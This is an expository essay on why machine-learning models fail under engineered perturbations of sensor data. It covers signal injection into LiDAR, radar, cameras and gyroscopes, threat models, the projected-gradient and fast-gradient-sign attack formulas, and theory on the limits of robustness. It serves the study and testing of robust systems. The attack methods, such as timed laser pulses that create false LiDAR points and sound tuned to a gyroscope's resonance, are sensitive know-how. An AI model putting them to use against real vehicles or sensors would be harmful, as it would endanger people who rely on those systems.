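# Why machine-learning systems fail under engineered manipulation of sensor data, and the tools needed to test them

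## How sensor data reaches a model, and what an attacker can change

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted until the function's answers fit a large collection of examples. Many models take their input from sensors. Driver-assistance software uses cameras and radar, a drone's flight controller uses a gyroscope, and an oilfield monitor uses pressure gauges. Developers normally test these models under benign conditions, which may include noise, fog and broken parts but not inputs chosen to make the model fail. A model that makes very few errors in these tests can still fail when someone makes a small, calculated change to its input, or to the scene or signal behind the input. Such a change is called an engineered perturbation. An input with an engineered perturbation is called an adversarial example if the model's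 answer has changed but the correct answer has not.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself before the model goes into service. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model while it is in use, without changing the model. The subject here is evasion only.

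### The path of one reading

When a stop sign reflects light into a car's camera, the light first strikes a transducer, the part of any sensor that turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. In a camera, this is a grid of light-sensitive cells. The signal is weak and noisy. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2025), a systematisation of research on sensor hardware, lists the usual next steps: an amplifier enlarges the signal, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the result at regular intervals and turns each measurement into a number. A communication interface passes the numbers to a computer. Software there preprocesses the picture by correcting its colours, shrinking it and rescaling its values, and the model receives the result as a long list of numbers.

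The model outputs another list. For a camera, each entry gives a box around an object, a label and a confidence score, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles that shares its short title with the hardware survey. A planner predicts where the objects will go and picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking commands. Each module relies on the one before it being correct, so an early error carries through to the later ones. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces one such chain, in which a laser pulse enters a sensor, the perception model outputs an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle brakes hard, which changes what the sensors measure next.

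An attacker can interfere at several points between the scene and the model. In the scene itself, a printed or shaped object (an adversarial object) can mislead the model even when every sensor works correctly. An attacker can also send light, sound or radio energy into a sensor to make its output false, which is called signal injection. The wiring after the sensor is exposed too, because any wire can act as an antenna. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) models the input to the analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) as the sum of the sensor's signal, environmental noise and whatever an adversary has added along the way. The ADC then digitises this sum. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that analogue measurements carry no authentication, nothing like the digital signature that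 lets a computer check who sent a message. Encrypting the digitised readings protects them from later tampering, but they may already be false. After the ADC, an intruder on the network can rewrite the readings, which is an ordinary computer security problem, but the model fails in the same way.

The amplifier and filter fail to remove a false signal partly because real components depart from their ideal behaviour, and Xiao and colleagues organise their account around those departures. One is saturation. Above a certain input the output goes flat, and *Sensor Security* (2022) notes that nobody can then recover the exact input. Another is aliasing. An ADC that samples too slowly for a fast oscillation records it as a slow one, much as a wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards. An oscillation at frequency ω, sampled at rate ω_s, shows up at |ω − kω_s|, where k is the whole number nearest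 to ω/ω_s. Filters in front of the ADC should stop such oscillations, but real filters leak when the signal is strong, so energy from well outside the intended band can end up as a plausible reading inside it.

Manufacturers mostly do not look for a sensor's unintended responses. According to Xiao and colleagues, sensor testing concentrates on accuracy with the signals the sensor is meant to measure, tests for electromagnetic interference cover limited frequency ranges, and datasheets omit the unintended responses. Xiao and colleagues also caution that many stray signals are harmless in practice. Ordinary radio interference, for instance, rarely affects microscopic mechanical sensors, probably because their conductors are far too small to pick it up. Still, the assumption of benign conditions is built into the hardware before a model receives any data.

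### How four sensors produce numbers

A **camera** measures how much light reaches each cell through a red, green or blue filter, and typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software has to infer distances because the camera doesn't record them.

**LiDAR** sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the delay, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds means a surface is about 15 metres away. Repeating this in many directions produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D positions. Because LiDAR calculates distance from when light arrives, a pulse from an attacker's laser that arrives at the right moment creates a point where there is no object.

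**Radar** in cars usually transmits a radio wave in repeated sweeps of steadily rising frequency, and mixes the echo with the outgoing wave. The difference between the two frequencies grows with the distance to the object, and the echo's shift from one sweep to the next gives the object's speed. Khan and colleagues note that radar keeps working in fog and rain but resolves less detail than a camera or LiDAR.

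A **motion sensor** contains a tiny silicon mass on springs. In an accelerometer, the mass lags behind when the device speeds up, and a circuit measures the displacement. In a gyroscope, the mass vibrates constantly, and rotation pushes it sideways. The mass has a resonant frequency, and sound near that frequency can shake it as if the device were moving.

In all four the number is an inference from a physical effect, and something other than the intended cause can produce the same effect.

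### Noise, weather, faults and attacks

Readings differ from those in the training data for several reasons, which are easily confused. Random noise is the fluctuation present in any measurement. A natural change of conditions is a change in the world, such as snow, a new type of lorry or a different city. A sensor fault corrupts the measurement without any change in the world. *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), a study of self-repairing sensor networks, makes the same distinction between faults and changed conditions. Its fault episodes alter the acquisition channel (bias, saturation, lost samples, dead regions, timing errors) but keep the underlying mix of situations the same. An engineered perturbation may look like noise, changed conditions or a fault, but somebody chose it to make the model err.

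The definition depends on cause, which the data often do not reveal. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure. In a simulation from *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), an operator watches 15 instruments and a trustworthy weather station, and must assign a probability to each of four explanations: normal operation, fault, environment, and attack. The simulation draws the sizes of faults and attacks from the same range, and on a single instrument a drifting fault is statistically similar to an attacker's slow ramp. Coordination is a better clue, because 85% of the simulated faults hit one sensor, while 70% of the attacks alter two or more sensors behind the same gateway, the device that collects their readings. The researchers chose those proportions,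 so they are assumptions about attackers, not findings, and an attacker who knew of such a detector could alter only one sensor.

An unlucky reflection occurs by chance and passes, but an attacker can choose when to cause a failure and can reuse an input that has worked. Failures can therefore be more common under attack, and the failure rate in benign operation is little help in estimating how common.

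### Average error and worst-case error

The same point has a mathematical form, and it begins with how developers train a model. They collect pairs of an input x and its correct answer y, and choose a loss function, a formula that grows as the model's answer f(x) gets further from y. A computer then adjusts the parameters to bring down the average loss over the collected pairs. The developers test the result on pairs they had set aside, drawn from the same source. The quantity they are trying to make small is

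$$E[\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x), y)\,],$$

where E means the average over inputs as that source produces them.

A good test score is evidence only about this average. If every ordinary image has a slightly altered version that the model gets wrong, but cameras almost never produce those versions, the errors will not affect the test score. Running more tests of the same kind helps little. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

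Somebody worried about attack needs a different quantity,

$$E\big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{loss}(f(x+\delta), y)\,\big],$$

in which δ is a change to the input and the maximum runs over every change the attacker may make. The average over inputs remains. Inside it, though, each input now counts at its worst permitted version, however rarely that version would occur by itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this expression the standard way of stating the problem, and trace its form back to Abraham Wald's work on robust optimisation.

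With no limit on δ, an attacker could replace the picture of a stop sign with a picture of a yield sign, and "yield" would then be the correct answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change they assume the attacker can make. For images, it is usually a cap on the change to each colour value of each pixel. A budget works equally well for other sensor readings. *MDRC* (2026) studies traffic lights that a learned controller adjusts using road sensors. It compares random noise of bounded strength with noise under the same bound that the attacker picks, based on how the controller works, to move its decision as far as possible.

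### Searching for a bad perturbation

Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly. An image has thousands of values, and the combinations of small changes to them are far too many to try. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent. It borrows the machinery of training and turns it round. In training, the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the loss) tells the computer how to change the parameters so that the loss falls. The attack holds the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, to make the loss rise. One step, with Mądry and colleagues' formula rewritten in terms of δ, is

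$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \mathrm{loss}(f(x+\delta), y))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient for each pixel value shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved outside the budget back within it. The attack repeats these steps many times, and usually restarts from several random points in case one run gets stuck.

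To test the search, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to do much better, but granted that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist that gradients do not lead to. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still answers correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Showing that no perturbation within the budget can succeed requires a proof, called a certificate.

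In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) measured the same networks' average error, their error under random perturbations, and their error under perturbations found by search. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each made up of 3,072 numbers, and allowed each number to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their results cover an ordinarily trained network and one trained to withstand most, but not necessarily all, random perturbations.

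| Share of test images answered correctly | Ordinary training | Training for most perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 94.38% | 93.82% |
| Random perturbations, averaged over 100 draws per image | 91.31% | 93.77% |
| Images on which at least 99% of random perturbations do no harm | 79.17% | 88.55% |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.25% | 0.71% |

The budget is identical in the last three rows. Random changes lower the ordinary network's accuracy by three percentage points, while chosen changes remove nearly all of it. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) described the same contrast years earlier and put bounds on how large it can be. I think the right-hand column is more instructive, because that network does better on every random test but no better under attack. Harmful perturbations can be so rare that random sampling almost never hits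 one, even though a search finds one for nearly every picture.

Robey and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They consider the worst case too conservative a standard, because it makes a model give up everyday accuracy to guard against a small fraction of improbable inputs, and they propose robustness to most perturbations instead. That is reasonable if noise and vibration are the only threats, but it fails when an attacker is searching for those improbable inputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that the worst case matters even without an attacker, because a determined adversary's inability to make a system fail is strong evidence that no unforeseen accident will either.

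### Threat models

A robust accuracy figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder to obtain. Capabilities include the budget and whether the attacker can change the digital input directly or must work through the physical world. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, nobody can falsify the claim that a defence works, because its author can always reply that a successful attack did not count. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, applies the point to attack success rates, which are not directly comparable when the attackers had different capabilities or goals.

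An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows it completely, to black-box, where the attacker has no access to its internals and can at most submit inputs and observe answers. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey area between them, for example an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have the parameters of a car's vision system, but the argument for white-box testing is Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that says to assume the enemy knows how the system works, because such secrets leak. Hardware researchers also apply the two terms to knowledge of the sensor. Xiao and colleagues call an attack white-box if it needs details of the sensor, such as its resonant frequency, whatever the attacker knows about the model.

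The per-pixel budget is the weakest part of this framework when the input comes from a sensor. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited but defend it as a well-defined exercise. In their view, passing the test proves little about realistic attackers, but failing it almost certainly means failing against them too. The first claim is surely right, but the second is a judgement that is open to doubt for physical attacks. A person with a sticker or a laser can change some readings far beyond any ε in the table above, but cannot set thousands of pixels one by one to exact values, and has to cope with distance, angle and daylight. The physical attacker and the per-pixel attacker can therefore each make changes that the other cannot. A more sensible budget for LiDAR might limit how many false points an attacker can add and where, and one for a gyroscope might limit the strength and frequency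 of the sound that reaches it.

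## Mathematical arguments for why accurate models can be fragile

Random changes barely hurt the ordinary network that Robey and colleagues tested, but deliberately chosen changes of the same size made it fail almost every time. Researchers first attributed such failures to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behavior is enough to cause them, because many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Later theorists asked whether any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) could do better, and how much data, how much computation or how many parameters it would need.

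The mathematics is mostly undisputed, but researchers disagree about whether photographs and sensor readings meet its assumptions. Human vision is an awkward counterexample to the more pessimistic conclusions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. The qualification matters because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system and run the same attack on it.

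### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The total moves furthest if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\delta_i \;=\; \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; \varepsilon m n,$$

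where m is the average size of a weight. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total moves further the more inputs there are.

Random changes have much less effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and for weights of similar size the total typically moves by about εm√n. Aligned changes therefore move the total about √n times as far as random ones. That factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 numbers. It is less than 2 for the three numbers that a gyroscope reports at one instant, but about 55 again for a model that reads a thousand gyroscope samples in a row.

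Deep networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance any smooth function nearly is. Near an input x,

$$\mathrm{loss}(f(x+\delta), y)\ \approx\ \mathrm{loss}(f(x), y) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i,$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the same sum as before with g in place of w, so the same choice maximises it:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\mathrm{loss}(f(x), y)).$$

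Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. Unlike projected gradient descent, it calculates the gradient only once and makes the full allowed change to the input in a single step.

For logistic regression, a linear model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, the method finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the altered digits easily. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits at the same ε. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, changed its answer for a photograph after a perturbation about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

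*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a good objection to extending the argument to deep networks. Many of these networks are made of linear pieces joined together, and the paper counts exactly how many pieces a straight line through the input space crosses. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more joins than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the result rules out only the literal version, in which the network has one constant slope from the image to its adversarial version. The attack can still work if the slope keeps roughly the same direction from piece to piece. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use much the same calculation to predict attacks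 on small linear networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions.

### A worked example with ten thousand weak readings

The linear argument doesn't account for the extra evidence that more inputs bring. Because of that evidence, a model's total on an unmanipulated input may grow as fast as the damage an attacker can do. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised a mathematical model that makes this comparison exact, and its weak features are enough to show the effect.

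Suppose the correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a classifier receives 10,000 readings, each equal to 0.03y plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single reading is nearly useless because its sign matches y only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 readings keeps the mean at 0.03y but divides the standard deviation by √10,000 = 100, reducing it to 0.01. The sign of the average is then wrong only when the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction. The accuracy is therefore Φ(3) = 99.87%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

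Now an attacker shifts every reading by 0.06 against the label. The average has a new mean of −0.03y and the same spread, so the accuracy drops to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. Each shift is about a seventeenth of the noise in a reading, so no single reading looks odd. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel in the average, adding variation with a standard deviation of 0.0006, which is much smaller than the existing noise.

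| Change to every reading | Mean of the average when y = +1 | Standard deviation of the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.01000 | 99.87% |
| 0.06, random signs | 0.03 | 0.01002 | 99.86% |
| 0.06, against the label | −0.03 | 0.01000 | 0.13% |

This is why tests with random noise miss engineered perturbations. For a random draw to overturn a typical input, about three-quarters of its 10,000 signs would have to point against the label, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰. Adding random noise during training fails for the same reason. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with added noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of fast-gradient-sign examples, about as many as a network trained without noise.

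Any accurate classifier would collapse under this attack, whether or not it uses averaging. The attack gives readings with y = +1 exactly the distribution that honest readings have when y = −1, and vice versa, so any classifier's accuracy under attack equals its error rate on honest readings. Unlimited training data would not help, and neither would a detector that inspects the readings. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalizes this argument by calculating how much an attacker must alter the data to turn one class's distribution into the other's, then deriving a minimum error for every classifier, even one that makes no mistakes on unaltered data.

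Even when the altered readings look exactly like the other class, one extra reading in the full model of Tsipras and colleagues usually still supports the original answer. This reading is right 95% of the time, and small shifts cannot overturn it. A classifier that uses only this reading is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Any classifier that reaches 99% must rely on the weak readings, called non-robust features, and its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may ignore such features, which would explain both why people resist the attack and why models beat them on some benchmarks.

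The example depends mainly on the assumption that the readings are independent. If every pair of readings had a correlation of just 0.01, as they might when one lamp lights a whole scene, the accuracy of the average would fall to about 62% and there would be no accurate model to attack. So the example fits tasks with many weak and nearly independent cues. It is also unusual in that all the readings lean the same way, so a constant calibration offset of −0.06 would ruin the classifier whenever y = +1. In a model whose weights have mixed signs, a constant offset largely cancels, so an attacker needs to know the signs. But the data largely determine those signs, so the attacker can learn them from a second model trained on similar data. Tsipras and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

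### How close the nearest error is

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network classified 20 million random test points without a mistake. A search that stayed on the spheres still found mistakes, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

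The explanation is a property of high-dimensional spheres known as concentration of measure. The squares of a point's n coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n, and nearly all of the surface lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of any equator. The errors stay furthest from everything else if they all sit in a cap around one pole. Yet a cap that covers just 1% of the surface has to stretch to within 2.33/√n of the equator, which puts it next to almost every other point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

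$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

whatever kind of model it is. In 500 dimensions this comes to 0.10 at 99% accuracy. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises it to 0.21.

The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. Even for such data, neither the errors nor the fragility is inevitable. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a classifier can use a point's distance from the centre, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives a method that learns a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. One of Gilmer and colleagues' networks, with a design that suits spheres, reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. They then started the same network from a perfect solution and trained it further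 in the usual way. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues searched for an error set as far as possible from ordinary digits. They found one that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. Geometrically, a network could therefore be about five times as robust without being more accurate on ordinary digits.

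A second group of theorems covers every classifier, including those with no ordinary errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated an image as a point in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. They let U be the highest density of a class relative to data spread evenly through the cube. If a classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

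$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

it either gets a random member of the class wrong or has an error within straight-line distance ε of it. For evenly spread data U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is 99.97%. A cube with 3,072 dimensions is 55 units from corner to corner, so the nearest error is very close indeed.

Images are not evenly spread, and the formula is extremely sensitive to that. Suppose the images in a class fill only half the range of each of the 3,072 values. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, equivalent to changing every value by a third of its full range. For the usual per-pixel budget on CIFAR-10, a cap of 8/255, the formula gives a negative value even if the data are evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof would not make the per-pixel bound useful, because some sets come close to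 matching it.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions itself matters by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the larger images. But they proved that the limit on how robust any classifier can be stays the same if the allowed perturbation grows in proportion, so the extra fragility came from training. CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile than networks for enlarged digits of about the same dimension, which they attribute to the greater variety of the photographs. They conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed.

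*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function turns d random numbers into an image, and that a unit change in those numbers changes the image by at most L. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier, more than 80% of images lie within 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image has a size of about √d on the same scale, so 2L is comparatively small when d is large and the function is smooth. The theorem would also apply to human vision, so the paper concludes that if people do resist small perturbations, natural images cannot come from a function that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

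Their measurements are more useful than the theorem for judging real networks. They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using an image generator with d = 100. By this estimate, any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of the images by a perturbation no larger than 10% of the image's size. Perturbations of 0.02% were enough to fool an ordinary network on a quarter of the images, and 0.2% was enough for a network trained to resist attack. If the generator is a fair model of the photographs, these networks fail at perturbations 50 to 500 times smaller than the limit, and concentration cannot explain the gap.

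One objection to these theorems is that real images occupy only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions out of 3,072. This weakens the concentration argument but makes another possible. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, observe that when data occupy few dimensions, many directions lead away from them. Training can put the boundary between classes in the right place for the data but the wrong place a short distance away from them. Under this account, a better boundary may exist, but training does nothing to favor it.

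Recent theory has not settled the question. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks, the usual design for images, when the weights are random, but the proof does not cover trained networks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) leaves open whether adversarial examples are inevitable for natural images or might be avoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-like treatment of deep-learning theory, concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, which is consistent with the numbers above.

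### How many examples robustness takes

Perhaps robust classifiers exist, but networks have seen too few examples to find them. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can happen. In their model, an input has d values, and an example of class y is yθ plus random noise, where θ is a fixed list of d numbers, each about 1 in size. The noise on each value has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

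A single example is enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as its weights. Those weights are mostly noise, which does little harm on an honest input because the noise in the weights and the noise in the input are unrelated and tend to cancel. An attacker, though, can exploit every weight, including the part that is noise. By the linear argument the attack moves the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If the classifier averages N examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to σ/√N, and the attack moves the total by roughly εdσ/√N. The honest signal is about d. The signal wins only when

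$$N \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm's average error under attack is close to 50%. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, √d is about 55, so resisting attack takes more examples, but not an enormous number.

The number of extra examples needed for robust learning also depends heavily on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model of the data, in which each value is either +1 or −1. Rounding every input value to the nearer of the two removes small perturbations completely, so robust learning takes no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST is close to this case, and adding a rounding step to a network made robustness much easier to learn. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against attacks fitted its training images even under attack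 but reached only 47% robust accuracy on new ones. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data, but it could have other causes.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if a robust classifier exists and computing time is unlimited, the number of examples that suffice to identify it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) supports this view with a proof in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, the standard way to work out how many examples will guarantee a good classifier whatever the source of the data. By this measure, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from constant factors.

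The PAC result is consistent with that of Schmidt and colleagues because the two concern different sources of data. The PAC result concerns the hardest sources, on which ordinary learning of a linear classifier already takes a number of examples proportional to d, far more than √d. Schmidt and colleagues chose an easy source, on which ordinary learning takes one example. Natural photographs are probably nearer to the easy end, since ordinary training does so well on them, so robustness may well require more examples there. Human vision has little bearing on this, because a person has seen far more than 50,000 photographs and did not start from random weights.

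More data cannot remove every kind of fragility, either. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes a proof that some loss remains in the worst case even for a learner that knows the distribution of the data exactly. The ten thousand weak readings are a simple example of this.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why every known method is vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They take human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, and make a case that the obstacle is computation.

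The evidence is a constructed task for which an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate linear classifier. A reasonable number of examples also contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and they include the gradient descent that trains neural networks. In the task, two well-separated groups of points are hidden in a randomly chosen slice of a high-dimensional cloud. Their averages match the cloud's so closely that such an algorithm needs an exponential number of queries to locate the slice.

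In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) then built a task that is hard for any efficient algorithm to learn if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A robust classifier for the task does exist, and it tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs.

The results prove that an easy ordinary task can have an intractable robust version, which nobody had shown before. But both tasks were designed to be hard, and there is no evidence that the structure in photographs or LiDAR returns is hidden in the same way. The results therefore don't establish whether recognizing stop signs is such a task. Human vision is evidence that a robust classifier exists, but not that a learner can find one efficiently.

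*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes an earlier efficient algorithm that fits a polynomial while limiting its sensitivity to noise, rounds it to a two-valued function, and then corrects that function locally until it withstands perturbations. The paper also notes that learning the full class of functions it studies can take exponentially many examples without assumptions about the data. An efficient method for real sensors would therefore have to exploit some regularity in their readings, which theorists have not yet identified.

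### How large a robust model must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs. They measured fragility by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the model's output changes as its input moves. A model with a small L cannot change its answer sharply over a short distance. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved that fitting the examples more closely than the noise in their labels allows requires

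$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof uses the fact that, in high dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that one such function matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For any of them to have a decent chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

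Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, whose MNIST networks jumped from 10% to 90% robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, which has about 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, while the networks that researchers had trained for robustness on it had 100 million to 1 billion. As they acknowledge, these comparisons are highly speculative, because the estimates depend on a guess at the effective dimension and the law concerns the fit to training data, not robust accuracy on new images.

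The assumption behind "nearly the same value almost everywhere" is isoperimetry, which holds for spheres, cubes and Gaussian clouds. Bubeck and Sellke expect it to hold for data on suitably curved low-dimensional surfaces, but nobody has shown that photographs qualify. Without isoperimetry, far fewer parameters may be needed, and according to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which surveys later versions of the law, gives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for general data of bounded size. For 60,000 images in 20 dimensions, that is about 1.7 before constants, which is not a steep slope. Human vision doesn't contradict the law, because a brain has far more adjustable connections than any of these networks.

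The law sets a minimum model size, but a model that exceeds it can still be fragile if its training never rewards smoothness. The law applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the label noise allows, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer can avoid it by stopping training before that point.

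## Controlled experiments on what networks learn from benign data

Theorems can show what might make a classifier fragile, but they can't establish what actually does in a trained network. To find out, researchers have altered the training data or the width of a network's layers and measured how its vulnerability changed. Nearly all used photographs or synthetic data. Some propose that networks rely on patterns people cannot see, others that they store too many concepts in too few dimensions, and others that they accept far too wide a range of inputs as examples of each class.

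### Training on images that look mislabelled

The ten thousand weak readings in the last section were useful on honest data and easy to overturn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs contain anything similar. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

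$$E[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it also passes a harder test,

$$E\big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\,\big] > 0,$$

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Their main experiment began with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, computed a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the altered image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "ship" and ships marked "cat". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10%. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly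 from the perturbations. A perturbation towards "ship" therefore contains something also present in photographs of ships.

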